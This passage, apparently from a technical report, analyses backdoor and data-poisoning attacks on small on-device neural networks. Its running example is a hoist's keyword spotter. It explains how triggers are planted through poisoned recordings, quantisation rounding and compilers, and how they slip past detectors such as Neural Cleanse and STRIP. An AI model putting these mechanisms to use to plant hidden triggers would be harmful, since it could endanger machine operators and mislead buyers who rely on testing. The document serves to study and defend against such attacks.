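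Hommes and colleagues tested the method on their 8-bit networks. On the digit reader, it reconstructed the trigger at exactly the planted pixel. It also detected the backdoor in the photo network, but only narrowly, with an index of 2.38. It missed triggers that faults created deep inside the network, because no small change to the input has the same effect.

Some detectors look for a class whose trigger is unusually small compared with the others, so attackers can also evade them by planting a backdoor for every class. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) did this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*. They report 100% success with no loss of accuracy, and the leading detectors of the time missed the attack. The image-specific triggers of Wei and colleagues cause a different problem, since no single pattern works on every image.

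Pruning tries to remove a backdoor rather than find its trigger. Gu and colleagues had seen three groups of neurons in their road-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. In a method called Fine-Pruning, which makes use of this pattern, the buyer runs clean inputs through the network, deletes the neurons that stay inactive, and retrains the network a little to recover any lost accuracy.

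Huckelberry and colleagues prefer pruning for TinyML because the buyer can do all the work before the model goes onto the device. Pruning also makes the network smaller. However, a network already squeezed into tens of kilobytes may have few idle neurons, so deleting even a small number could hurt accuracy.

Pruning fails if the same neurons handle both the normal task and the backdoor. *BadSNN* (2026) planted such a backdoor in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in short pulses, and two pruning methods failed to remove it. One of them, adversarial neuron pruning, did weaken the three older attacks used for comparison, and plain retraining on clean data also sharply reduced their success. A hoist maker with an open project could therefore try retraining first, as long as it retrained more than the last layers and then measured the accuracy again.

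(Backdoors that stay dormant until quantisation can get past detectors that work well on float models.)

### Detectors that need only queries

A buyer with a compiled library has fewer options. The simplest is to look at which wrong answers the model gives. Liu and colleagues noticed that a clean face recogniser's mistakes were spread almost evenly over all possible names, while the backdoored one's were concentrated on the attacker's target.

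In the hoist maker's test, the model got 83 of the 1,000 recordings wrong. If those mistakes were spread evenly over 12 answers, about 7 of them would be "go". A count of 30 would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove that the model has a backdoor, since "no" and "go" sound alike and even a model without one will mix them up. The check also fails if the backdoor never affects ordinary inputs, as with a trigger pixel that is always dark in normal images.

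STRIP, a better-known method, checks each input as it arrives. It mixes the input separately with several clean ones and measures how much the model's answers vary. If someone says "stop" and the recording is mixed with each of 20 other words, the answers should vary widely. If the recording also contains a tone that forces the answer "go", the model will still answer "go" for most of the mixtures.

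The usual measure of this scatter is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the probability the network gives to one class. With 12 classes the maximum is about 3.6 bits. If the network gives "go" a probability of 98% and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is only about 0.2 bits. STRIP rejects inputs whose average entropy is too low. If the library returns only the winning word, a buyer could run a cruder version of this test by counting how often the answer stays the same.

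STRIP detected the one-pixel triggers in both of Hommes and colleagues' networks but missed the fault triggers. A more basic limitation for buyers is that it checks inputs rather than models, so a backdoored model passes if none of the test recordings contains the trigger.

To be useful, this defence would have to run in the finished product. With 20 mixtures, the hoist would have to run the network 21 times for every word, which would increase the network's energy use by a similar factor. A device on mains power might manage that, depending on how fast it has to respond, but it would probably take too much energy for a sensor on a coin cell. Huckelberry and colleagues also consider defences that disable triggers at run time less suitable for TinyML.

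Some other filters are specific to speech. *SpeechGuard* (2026) proposes detecting suspicious audio and cleaning it before it reaches the model, and tests this on lightweight keyword networks. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack on a large speech recogniser that used environmental sounds, and notes that voice activity detection, which picks out the parts of a recording that contain speech, could weaken it. Voice activity detection wouldn't help the hoist much if the tone plays while someone is speaking. The paper also describes triggers made from properties of the speech itself, such as the acoustics of a particular room, and these triggers survive input filters.

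The remaining approach is to train a classifier to recognise backdoored models. MNTD is the usual example. The buyer trains many small models for the same task, some clean and some with backdoors, and sends all of them the same set of queries. The classifier, itself a neural network, learns from their answers to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. The buyer then sends the same queries to the purchased model, and the classifier uses the answers to predict whether that model has a backdoor.

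This method suits a buyer with black-box access because it needs only the model's outputs, preferably with scores. The device answers queries and a PC does the rest. Training a thousand networks with 38,600 parameters each also takes much less computation than training a thousand large ones. But a hoist maker that couldn't train its own keyword spotter would probably have to pay a laboratory to do the work.

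The classifier may miss backdoors that work differently from those in its training set. No such classifier can catch the query-undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, provided their cryptographic assumptions hold. *Prompting the Unseen* proposes another detector for models that the buyer can only query.

### What the buyer of the keyword spotter would see

The trigger has to get through the hoist's microphone and electronics. Attackers have used ultrasound against speech systems because people can't hear it, but the recordings in the public speech-command set have 16,000 samples per second, so they can only represent sounds up to 8,000 Hz, which most people can hear. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) found that an ultrasonic trigger rarely worked on these recordings, while natural sounds such as rain succeeded more than 99% of the time in one network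 trained on poisoned data.

An attacker would therefore do better with a sound that nobody notices. *You Are the Trigger* lists birdsong, footsteps and background noise among the triggers that researchers have tried. *SPBA* (2025) adds to this list changes in the pitch or character of the voice. A common sound is riskier for the supplier, because someone testing the hoist outdoors might set off the backdoor by accident. A faint tone at a particular pitch is less likely to occur by chance.

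The hoist maker's acceptance test would show a normal overall score and, if the supplier had trained the model carefully, normal scores for "stop", "left" and the other words. The backdoor changes only the values of the weights, so the int8 file would be the same size as a clean one, and each answer would take the same time.

Months later, an operator says "stop" while the tone is playing, and the hoist's model classifies it as "go". The operator repeats the word after the tone has ended, and the hoist stops. The model gets about one word in twelve wrong anyway, so the operator will probably blame noise. If the hoist saved the recording, an engineer could run that clip through the model and get "go" every time, while a new recording of the same operator saying "stop" would usually give the right answer.

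## Experiments with poisoned training data

A supplier can train a keyword spotter honestly and still sell one with a backdoor if somebody else tampered with the recordings. The supplier can then truthfully assure a hoist maker buying the model that it planted nothing, even though the model contains a backdoor.

An attacker who can change only the training data controls a share of the examples, so the experiments usually measure how large that share must be for the attack to work.

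The speech collection that Banbury and colleagues used has 2,618 speakers, who contributed about 40 recordings each on average. At that rate, 13 speakers account for 0.5% of the collection and 131 account for 5%. If Espressif's 500 crowdsourced speakers contribute equally, two or three of them account for 0.5% of the recordings and 25 account for 5%.

### Random wrong labels

The simplest kind of poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes some of the labels but not the recordings. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly flipped labels in a set of 8,000 handwritten digits and trained three small classical models on it. Logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit, was 90% accurate with correct labels, 87.7% with 5% of the labels wrong and 83% with 20% wrong. A random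 forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point with 20% wrong.

Random flips do little damage because the wrong labels are spread across the other classes. If 20% of the 3s get a random wrong label, 80% are still labeled "3", and each of the other nine labels gets about 2%. A model that learns the most common label for each shape will still be right. To ruin a model this way, an attacker therefore has to mislabel a lot of the data, and the supplier would probably notice the lower score before selling the model.

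### A fault confined to one class

An attacker can do more harm with fewer label flips by choosing which labels to flip. Suppose a contributor relabels every "stop" spoken in a high voice as "unknown", and high voices make up 38% of the "stop" recordings. With 12 equally common classes, the relabeled recordings are about 3% of the training data. If the network learns the false rule perfectly, it misses every high-voiced "stop". If it still gets 95% of the other "stop" recordings right, its accuracy on "stop" is 0.62 × 95%, or 59%.

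One class has lost 36 points, but averaged over the 12 classes, that lowers the overall score by only 3 points, from 95% to 92%. The model still passes, and the hoist maker has no clean copy to show that the score should be 95%.

The per-class table below makes the problem obvious. It assumes 100 test recordings of each class and also includes a model with the tone backdoor described earlier, which makes it classify 95% of other words as "go".

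| Test recordings | Honest data | High-voiced "stop" relabelled | Tone backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stop" | 95% | 59% | 95% |
| "go" | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Each of the other ten classes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All 1,200 recordings | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| "stop" with the tone (buyer doesn't test this) | 95% | 59% | 5% or less |

With 100 recordings, the margin of error on 59% is about 10 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Chance could explain a drop from 95% to 91%, and the buyer would need several hundred recordings per class to catch a fault that small. The hoist maker would also miss the fault if it recorded only its own staff and they all had deep voices, because "stop" would then score 95%.

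The backdoored model matches the clean one on every measurement in the table that the buyer can make. Splitting the results by class, speaker or accent doesn't reveal the backdoor, because none of those groups includes recordings with the trigger tone.

Khan and Abusaqer stamped a nine-pixel white square on 5% of the training digits and relabelled those images "0". Logistic regression kept its 90% accuracy but classified 98.6% of the other digits as "0" when they carried the square. The attack success rate was at least 96.7% across both image sets, all three models and every poisoning rate. The logistic regression model has only 7,850 adjustable numbers, about a fifth as many as the keyword spotter. It can detect the square without spare capacity by giving those nine pixels a large weight in the sum for "0".

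An attacker who poisons too much of the training data can expose the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) found that moderate poisoning was enough for a strong backdoor, while heavy poisoning sharply reduced accuracy on clean speech.

### Poisoning aimed at one input

An attacker can make a model misclassify one chosen input without adding a trigger to it. The attacker creates training examples that the network represents in nearly the same way as that input but that carry a different label. After training, the chosen input falls on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes, and other inputs are mostly unaffected.

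*VenoMave* (2020) applied data poisoning to speech recognition. Many recognisers treat a word as a sequence of short states, so the attack breaks the wrong answer into a series of smaller errors and poisons the states one at a time. The device receives ordinary audio, so a filter on the microphone has nothing to detect.

This is probably a poor way to attack a hoist, because the word "stop" sounds a little different each time someone says it. It suits a machine whose sensors produce similar readings every day.

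### Detectors that learn from their own sensors

Many industrial monitors use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. If a new reading differs too much from the network's reproduction, the monitor raises an alarm. Normal readings shift as pumps wear and seasons change, so operators often retrain the network on recent readings. Anyone who can falsify those readings can poison the training data without access to the supplier.

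Suppose a water tank's true level is 0 on some scale, the attacker wants to report 0.5, and the monitor tolerates a difference of 0.2. A sudden jump to 0.5 would raise an alarm. A false reading of 0.18 would not, and after retraining the monitor treats 0.18 as normal. The attacker can then report 0.35. After another round of retraining, 0.5 is within the tolerance. (Real retraining moves the network only part of the way each time, so it usually takes more steps.)

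In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) automated this process. Their program tries a false reading partway to the goal. If that reading raises an alarm, the program takes a smaller step; otherwise it retrains the network and continues. They used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, and simulated seven attacks that falsify a tank's water level.

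When the autoencoder processed two readings at a time, all seven attacks succeeded, after 1 to 11 poisoned sequences. When it processed 30 at a time, six succeeded, after 5 to 39. A lower alarm threshold also helped defend against the attacks, and the researchers could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this data. The test assumed an attacker who knew everything about the network, including when the operators would retrain it, and ran entirely in software on recorded data.

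By contrast, in the earlier paper *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik (2020) could hide only a small set of attack types and sizes, and concluded that these detectors resist poisoning better than image classifiers or malware detectors do. The two results are compatible if a gradual attack works only when the detector is loosely tuned or the attacker has plenty of time.

A detector trained once, before the sale, can also learn from bad data. For *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added readings from real attacks to the SWaT training data as if they were normal. They tested 11 detectors and scored them with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

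| Detector | F1 with clean data | F1 with 1% attack readings added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent autoencoder (LSTM) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.34 |

Local outlier factor and nearest neighbours compare each new reading with the most similar training readings. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the fifth-closest reading, and local outlier factor uses the closest 20. A small cluster of attack readings in the training set can therefore make similar attacks look normal. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises all the readings in a few combined measurements, so a 1% change in the training data hardly affects it. PCA's F1 score was 0.81 with clean data and never fell by more than 0.05, even with ten times as many attack readings. Adding small random noise to normal readings had little effect on any of the detectors.

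This is fairly good news for TinyML, although Ozbek and colleagues ran everything on a computing cluster. Their neighbour-based detectors store 50,000 readings of 44 numbers each, and these 2.2 million numbers would not fit in the NUCLEO board's 2 MB even at one byte each. The PCA detector needs fewer than 2,000 numbers. A small autoencoder could also fit on a microcontroller, but the autoencoders were less stable than PCA.

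A pump maker might be pleased with a poisoned detector after running it for a week on a healthy pump, because it raises no false alarms. The fault shows only in a test with real or simulated attacks. Ozbek and colleagues had labelled attacks to test with, and they assumed that nobody had tampered with their test data. A supplier who tests the detector on part of the same contaminated collection could count missed attacks as correct answers.

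### Everyday sounds as triggers

Speech commands are a common TinyML task, and several teams have poisoned them with sounds that nobody would find suspicious. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, which first appeared as a book chapter in 2023, assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the network and can only add recordings, for instance as a crowdsourced speaker. The researchers took 22,384 one-second clips of ten keywords and mixed rain, a whistle or birdsong into 5% of them:

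poisoned clip = s + αt

Here s is the recording, t is the trigger sound and α sets the trigger's volume. The researchers gave the poisoned clips the attacker's label and trained two networks, one convolutional and one recurrent. With rain as the trigger, the convolutional network's accuracy on clean speech fell from 92.8% to 92.2%, and the attack succeeded on 99.2% of clips with rain. The recurrent network's accuracy on clean speech fell by about two points, and the attack succeeded on 97.7% of clips with rain.

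Poisoning 2% of the clips was enough for a success rate above 90% in both networks. A tenth of a second of rain sound triggered the backdoor more than 90% of the time, and rain mixed in at a tenth of its original volume triggered it more than 85% of the time. The attack also worked on a set of 20 eating sounds, a task closer to the cough and snore detectors that suppliers sell.

Most of these tests added the trigger sound to audio files. In one test, the researchers instead recorded people speaking while cicadas sang outside and used those recordings as the poisoned examples. They report that the attack's success rate stayed high, so a trigger can still work when recorded through a real microphone with background noise. They didn't run the network on a microcontroller.

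A trigger such as rain or thunder doesn't need an attacker nearby while the hoist is in use. A hoist that mistakes "stop" for "go" in the rain would do so in every yard where it rains. A thunder trigger would cause the mistake less often, but a test would also be less likely to catch it.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Anyone who listens to a clip of someone saying "stop" can easily tell that the label "go" is wrong. To avoid mislabeled clips, an attacker can put the trigger only on clips of the target word. When the recording app asks for the word "go", the attacker says "go" while a faint tone plays in the room. The label is correct, and a reviewer would hear a slightly noisy recording.

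The network may still learn to associate the tone with "go", because the tone appears only with that word. But the word itself is enough to identify the label, so learning the tone does little to reduce the training error. Attackers therefore need more poisoned examples, or they distort the word so that the network has to rely on the tone.

In the rain experiments, the convolutional network needed about 1,000 poisoned clips with correct labels, 5% of the training data, before the attack's success rate passed 90%. The recurrent network needed more. The training set had roughly 20,000 clips of ten words, so if the words were about equally common, the attacker had to tamper with around half the clips of the target word. That would be possible for a company that sells the whole collection, but not for a few crowdsourced speakers.

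### Changed voices and compressed audio

Other attacks change the speech itself instead of adding background sound. *VSVC* (2022) uses voice-conversion software to make a recorded word sound as if another person said it, and that voice's timbre is the trigger. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) converts only part of the word. It breaks the recording into short speech sounds, groups similar ones, and replaces one group with the closest sounds from the trigger voice.

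They tested this on four speech networks, using 65,000 files of ten keywords. The attack needed 350 to 450 poisoned clips, or about 0.5% to 0.7% of the files, and succeeded 97% to 99% of the time. In their tests, VSVC had similar success rates with slightly fewer clips, so the advantage of the partial conversion is that it should be harder to notice. The main results list success rates and numbers of poisoned clips but not accuracy on clean speech, which a buyer would also want to know.

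Ultrasound succeeded 94% to 95% of the time in their tests but less than 15% of the time in the rain experiments, even though both teams used the same speech collection. Since those recordings can't hold an ultrasonic tone, the higher figure probably depends on how the researchers added the tone to the files. It is weak evidence of what a cheap microphone would pick up.

The full Pmeta-TLA method plants several backdoors at once and requires control of the training, so a data seller couldn't use it. It still worked against several defences. After the researchers retrained the networks on a clean sample, the attack succeeded more than 45% of the time. Removing high and low frequencies and adding babble noise to the incoming speech left the success rate around 95%.

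Huang, Yao and colleagues report no test through a loudspeaker and microphone, and none on a device. The attack would also be awkward to use against a hoist. *You Are the Trigger* points out that attacks of this type require someone to convert the speech at the moment of use. An operator who says "stop" normally won't set it off. The attacker would have to play a converted "stop" through a loudspeaker, and anyone who can do that could play a recording of "go" instead.

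Attackers can also use the traces of audio compression as a trigger. Formats such as MP3 discard details that listeners barely notice, and the traces this leaves differ from one recording to the next. Huang, Ren and colleagues used these traces as the trigger in *CBA*, presented at the speech conference Interspeech in 2025. Because the trigger varies with the recording, it is harder to find than a repeated sound. A hoist with its own microphone wouldn't normally compress audio, but one that takes commands from a phone app or a wireless headset might. Compression can also destroy a trigger that wasn't built for it, and Li, Chen and Chen (2026) designed the image attack in *Inevitable Encounters* to cope with this.

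A supplier could probably create a similar flaw by accident. If most of the "go" clips came from a contributor who sent compressed files, the network might learn to associate compression with "go".

### Filtering the data

The supplier can try to remove bad examples before training, starting by listening to a random sample of the clips. If 0.5% of the clips are poisoned, a sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of containing at least one. But the reviewer also has to recognise it. A "stop" labelled "go" looks like an ordinary clerical mistake, and a correctly labelled "go" with rain in the background seems normal.

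A supplier with some trusted recordings can train a model on them and flag clips where the model's prediction differs from the label. This catches crude label flipping but misses poisoned clips with correct labels. *SAGE* (2026) also starts from verified examples and uses similarity to them to clean the rest of the data.

A method called spectral signatures needs no trusted recordings. The supplier trains a network on all the data, then takes the clips of one label and looks at the list of numbers, r, that a late layer of the network produces for each clip. The score of a clip is

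score = (v · (r − m))²

where m is the average of these lists and v is the direction in which they vary most. If the network has learned a backdoor, the poisoned clips often form a separate cluster, and v points from one cluster to the other.

Suppose there are 4,000 clean clips of "go" and 400 poisoned ones. The average lies one eleventh of the way from the clean cluster to the poisoned one. Poisoned clips are ten times as far from the average as clean clips, so their scores are about 100 times as high. The supplier deletes the clips with the highest scores and trains again.

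If half the clips are poisoned, the average lies midway between the clusters, and poisoned and clean clips score the same. The attack with correct labels required roughly this mix. Huang, Yao and colleagues found that their poisoned clips scored only slightly higher than clean ones, but they tested about 50 of each. If they calculated the average from those clips alone, the equal mix could account for much of the result, and the method might do better on a real training set.

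Filters for audio quality, pitch or speaker identity can also catch clumsy voice conversion before training. Cai and colleagues, in *Toward Stealthy Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, say that their pitch and timbre triggers sound natural enough to get past human reviewers and automatic detectors. A stricter filter would remove more of these triggers but also clean recordings of unusual voices, and the model would then work less well for people with such voices.

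The supplier usually has to do all of this, because training data rarely comes with a model, as *VenoMave* notes. A hoist maker with a compiled library has no data to filter, but it can ask where the recordings came from, how many clips any one person could contribute, and whether the supplier tested each class on recordings from a separate source. A buyer with an open project that includes the data can run the filters itself. For a small model, it could also listen to every recording, since the whole public speech collection lasts about 29 hours.

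## Experiments with backdoors that appear when a model is converted for the device

A hoist maker with an open project could filter the recordings, search the float model for triggers and find nothing wrong. It would then quantise the model and ship an int8 version that nobody has inspected. Since 2021, several teams have shown how to plant a backdoor that works only after the float model is converted to int8.

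### How rounding can switch a backdoor on

In a layer with a step size S of 0.01 and a zero-point of 0, the converter stores a weight of 0.1245 (12.45 steps) as 12 and a weight of 0.1255 (12.55 steps) as 13. The device reads these back as 0.12 and 0.13, so a difference of 0.001 in the float model becomes a difference of 0.01 in the int8 model.

Rounding one weight has little effect, but an attacker can coordinate the rounding of many. Suppose a neuron in the keyword spotter adds up 100 weighted inputs, each of which is 1 when the tone plays and about 0.5 when it doesn't. The neuron switches on only if the sum exceeds 12.75. The attacker sets all 100 weights to 0.1251. In the float model, the tone gives a sum of 12.51, so the neuron stays off. In the int8 model, every weight is rounded to 0.13, so the tone gives a sum of 13 and the neuron switches on. Later layers then make the model answer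 "go".

On a recording without the tone, the sum is about 6.3 in the float model and 6.5 in the int8 model. Both are far below 12.75, so the two models give the same answer.

Ordinary rounding errors rarely do this because they go in both directions and mostly cancel out. Across 100 weights, random errors would typically shift the sum by about 0.03, whereas the attacker's weights all round the same way and shift it by 0.49.

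### The first attacks, in 2021

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, attacked the TensorFlow Lite converter without changing it. They first trained a network for two goals at once, to be clean as a float model and backdoored as an int8 model. The goals conflicted and the training was unstable, so they split it into two steps.

The first step was to train an ordinary backdoored float model on data with 1% poisoned images. Its int8 version inherited the backdoor. The second step was to retrain the float model on triggered images with the correct labels, so that it unlearned the backdoor. During this retraining, the step size S stayed fixed and each weight stayed within half a step of its rounded value. With S = 0.01, a weight stored as 13 could move anywhere between 0.125 and 0.135 and still round to 13. Converting the retrained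 model to int8 therefore restored the backdoor.

They used image networks for handwritten digits, a ten-class photo set and 43 classes of road signs. Three of their nine combinations show the pattern:

| Network and task | Float: clean accuracy | Float: attack success | Int8: clean accuracy | Int8: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, digits | 99.3% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| ResNet18, photos | 93.9% | 0.6% | 93.5% | 99.7% |
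| ResNet50, road signs | 98.7% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

Across all nine, the attack success rate was at most about 1% in the float model and at least 98.8% in the int8 model. The few successes in the float models are ordinary errors in which the model mistakes an input for the target class.

The buyer's choices during conversion made little difference. A converter usually needs sample inputs to set the range of the numbers that pass between layers, a step called calibration. When Ma and colleagues calibrated a photo network with pictures of road signs, the backdoor still worked every time. They reported the attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, which confirmed that adjusting the converter wouldn't stop it, because the weakness is in the general method of quantising a model after training.

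*Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (2021) describes a similar attack called QUASI, which also reached a success rate near 100% after normal quantisation. The paper deals with quantised models that third parties offer for free download. A user who finds a backdoor in one may ask for the float original, but the original behaves normally, so it is hard to prove that the supplier was responsible.

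Both attacks mainly threaten buyers who rely on an inspection of the float model, whether their own or someone else's. A supplier who delivers only an int8 file has little reason to use them, since an ordinary backdoor would work just as well, unless the supplier wants an outside laboratory to approve the float model first.

### Backdoors added by whoever does the rounding

Whoever converts a model can plant a backdoor in it, even if the supplier is honest. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack called QuRA, which needs neither the training data nor any control over training. Malicious code inside the quantisation tool controls whether each weight rounds up or down, so 0.1245 may become 13 instead of 12. The code needs calibration inputs, which users normally supply. For the smaller photo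 sets, 512 unlabelled images were enough.

QuRA first makes a trigger by adjusting a small square patch until it shifts the float model's output towards the attacker's answer. Then it works through the network one layer at a time. For each weight, it calculates which rounding direction helps the backdoor and which protects normal accuracy. When both are the same direction, it rounds that way. It ranks the conflicting weights by how much they help the backdoor compared with how much they hurt accuracy, and rounds only the top few per cent in the backdoor's favour. It rounds the remaining weights so that each layer's output on clean images stays close to the original.

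The paper's headline result is a 100% attack success rate on VGG-16 for a loss of about 0.8 points of accuracy. That figure is for 4-bit weights and a set of 100 photo classes. At 8 bits, the usual precision on microcontrollers, the attack was much less reliable:

| Network and number of classes | 4-bit: accuracy change | 4-bit: attack success | 8-bit: accuracy change | 8-bit: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
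| VGG-16, 10 | −0.6 | 99.9% | −0.6 | 61.3% |
| VGG-16, 100 | −0.9 | 100% | −0.4 | 83.6% |
| VGG-16, 200 | +0.9 | 89.9% | −9.6 | 98.5% |
| ResNet-18, 10 | −0.2 | 87.8% | −3.2 | 35.1% |
| ResNet-18, 100 | −1.9 | 96.2% | −11.8 | 70.9% |
| ResNet-18, 200 | +0.4 | 78.5% | −32.9 | 95.3% |

(The changes are in percentage points, compared with normal quantisation at the same precision.)

The likely reason is that a 4-bit step is about 17 times as large as an 8-bit step over the same range, so rounding up or down has much more effect. The network's design also matters. A small vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, had attack success rates above 98% even at 8 bits, with almost no loss of accuracy.

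An online converter that handled the hoist maker's model could therefore find it hard to plant a reliable backdoor in an int8 file by rounding alone, though it has other options, such as retraining the model before returning it. QuRA's advantage is that it can run automatically inside a popular tool, without the attacker seeing the customer's model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also note that the smallest devices may need 4-bit or 2-bit weights, which would let the attack change the weights more.

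A buyer who kept the float model can check the rounding. Ordinary rounding leaves every stored weight within half a quantization step of the original, while QuRA leaves some almost a full step away. But some legitimate tools also choose rounding directions to protect accuracy, and QuRA builds on one of these methods, so the buyer would have to know which method the converter is supposed to use. The check would also miss the attack on TensorFlow Lite, where every weight rounds to the nearest integer.

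### How far the weights have to move

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest change in the weights that can change a network's answer. In the simplest case, with one input and one layer, the formula reduces to

smallest weight change = ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

Here z is the list of numbers entering the layer, and d is the required change in the layer's output. The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squares.

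For the neuron in the hoist example, z is a list of 100 ones, so its length is 10. Changing the sum by 0.25 takes a weight change of length 0.025, which is 0.0025 for each weight. Rounding can move a weight by up to 0.005, so it can produce this change. If the tone affected only 25 inputs, each weight would have to move by 0.01, which is more than ordinary rounding allows. An attacker therefore needs a trigger that strongly affects many inputs of a layer, or small changes in several layers that add up.

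For changes spread over the whole network, Evans and Tanner give a looser limit. A change in the weights can alter the answer only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

The margin γ is the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its next-highest score. L measures how quickly the scores can change with the weights, and ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the vector of weight changes. If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, no backdoor can appear for that input.

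One test of this limit used a single image and a ResNet-18 trained to reveal a backdoor after pruning. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so a weight change smaller than 0.0032 could not alter the answer. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change of 0.0020, which was within the limit. Pruning 11% or more exceeded it, but the answer changed only at 17%, when the weight change had reached 0.091, almost 30 times the limit. L is estimated from how steeply the scores change at the current weights, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

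The limit would probably be of little use for checking an int8 keyword spotter. If each of its 38,600 weights moved by 0.005, the total change would have a length of 0.98. With a margin of 5, L would have to be below 3.6 to rule out a different answer, far less than in the ResNet-18. These rough figures leave out the rounding of the numbers that pass between layers. The buyer would also need the margin for an input that contains the trigger, because margins measured on clean recordings don't show what happens when the tone plays.

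The same paper shows that low-rank compression, like rounding, can activate a backdoor. Low-rank compression replaces a table of weights with a simpler one that takes less space. In a MobileNetV2 for ten classes of photo, reducing the rank of the last layer from 10 to 8 raised the attack success rate from 10.3% to 98.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 91.6%. A clean ten-class model would have an attack success rate of about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class.

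### Backdoors from compilers

A model compiler turns the network into instructions for a particular chip, often combining or reordering calculations to save time. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a malicious compiler that adds a backdoor during compilation. The backdoor worked on every triggered input and had no effect on clean ones. Its trigger, a long pattern of repetitions hidden in an image or text, is very unlikely to occur by chance in test data. The model file is clean before compilation, so a defender would have to find the backdoor in the machine code.

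Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without tampering with the compiler. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When a compiler reorders the sums, the model's scores change slightly. In tests with three widely used compilers, the scores changed by around a millionth or less, which didn't change any answer on 100 random test images.

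The attack amplifies these differences. The attacker splits the network at its first activation layer, which sets values below a threshold to zero. An optimisation program designs a trigger that produces unusually large values there. The attacker then looks for a threshold between the original model's value and the compiled model's slightly different one, so that only the compiled model crosses it when the trigger is present. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers to give the chosen answer whenever a value crosses the threshold.

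After compilation, the attack success rate was 100%, and the compiled models gave the same answers as the originals on every clean test image. Four detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, found no backdoors in the models before compilation.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face for inputs that get a different answer after the model is compiled. They found such inputs, which they call natural triggers, for 31 of the models. The search starts from inputs for which the model's top two scores are almost tied, so a tiny difference is enough to change the answer. This shows that compilation can change answers in popular models, but not that someone planted backdoors in them.

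These experiments ran floating-point models on a server processor and a graphics card. The attack may not carry over directly to a microcontroller running an integer model, because adding integers in a different order gives the same total as long as nothing overflows. The device still has to scale each total back to 8 bits, and two software libraries could round that result differently. It is an open question whether an attacker could exploit such a small difference in a keyword spotter. A malicious compiler like ImpNet's is a more direct threat, since it can insert any code into the program it generates.

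### Do detectors stop working on int8 models?

An ordinary backdoor, which already works in the float model, usually survives quantisation. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tests whether detectors can still find it afterwards. Pandey and Ye trained one ResNet-18 on the ten-class photo set and another on the 43-class road-sign set, each with a BadNets backdoor triggered by a white square of nine pixels. They ran five detectors on each model at three levels of precision.

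| Photo set and precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Detectors that found the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten classes, float | 90.8% | 99.8% | Neural Cleanse |
| Ten classes, int8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | None |
| Ten classes, 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | None |
| Road signs, float | 96.0% | 99.4% | Neural Cleanse |
| Road signs, int8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | None |
| Road signs, 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Neural Cleanse |

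The detection rate was already only 2 in 10 for the float models and fell to zero for the int8 models, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The other four detectors were STRIP, spectral signatures, Fine-Pruning and activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of poisoned examples in a late layer of the network. All four had already failed on the float models, so their failure at int8 doesn't show whether quantisation affects detection.

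The way Pandey and Ye ran the test may explain three of those failures. Their published procedure gives each detector the model and a set of clean data, so STRIP, spectral signatures and activation clustering have no triggered or poisoned examples to find. Pandey and Ye suggest that the cause may be the detectors' settings, which they took from the original papers without much tuning.

The finding about int8 therefore rests on Neural Cleanse and two models. On the float photo model, Neural Cleanse found a change of size 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1, which gives an index of about 2.9. On the int8 model, the size was 27.9 for every class, so the spread and the difference from the median were both zero and the index was undefined.

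Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding creates flat regions and jumps that trap the search. A simpler explanation is that Neural Cleanse had no gradients. It searches for a change to the input that alters the model's answer, while keeping that change small. If the model returns no gradient, only the second goal affects the search, and the change shrinks to the same size for every class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that current tools don't directly support gradients for quantised models, and Ma and colleagues say the same of TensorFlow Lite files.

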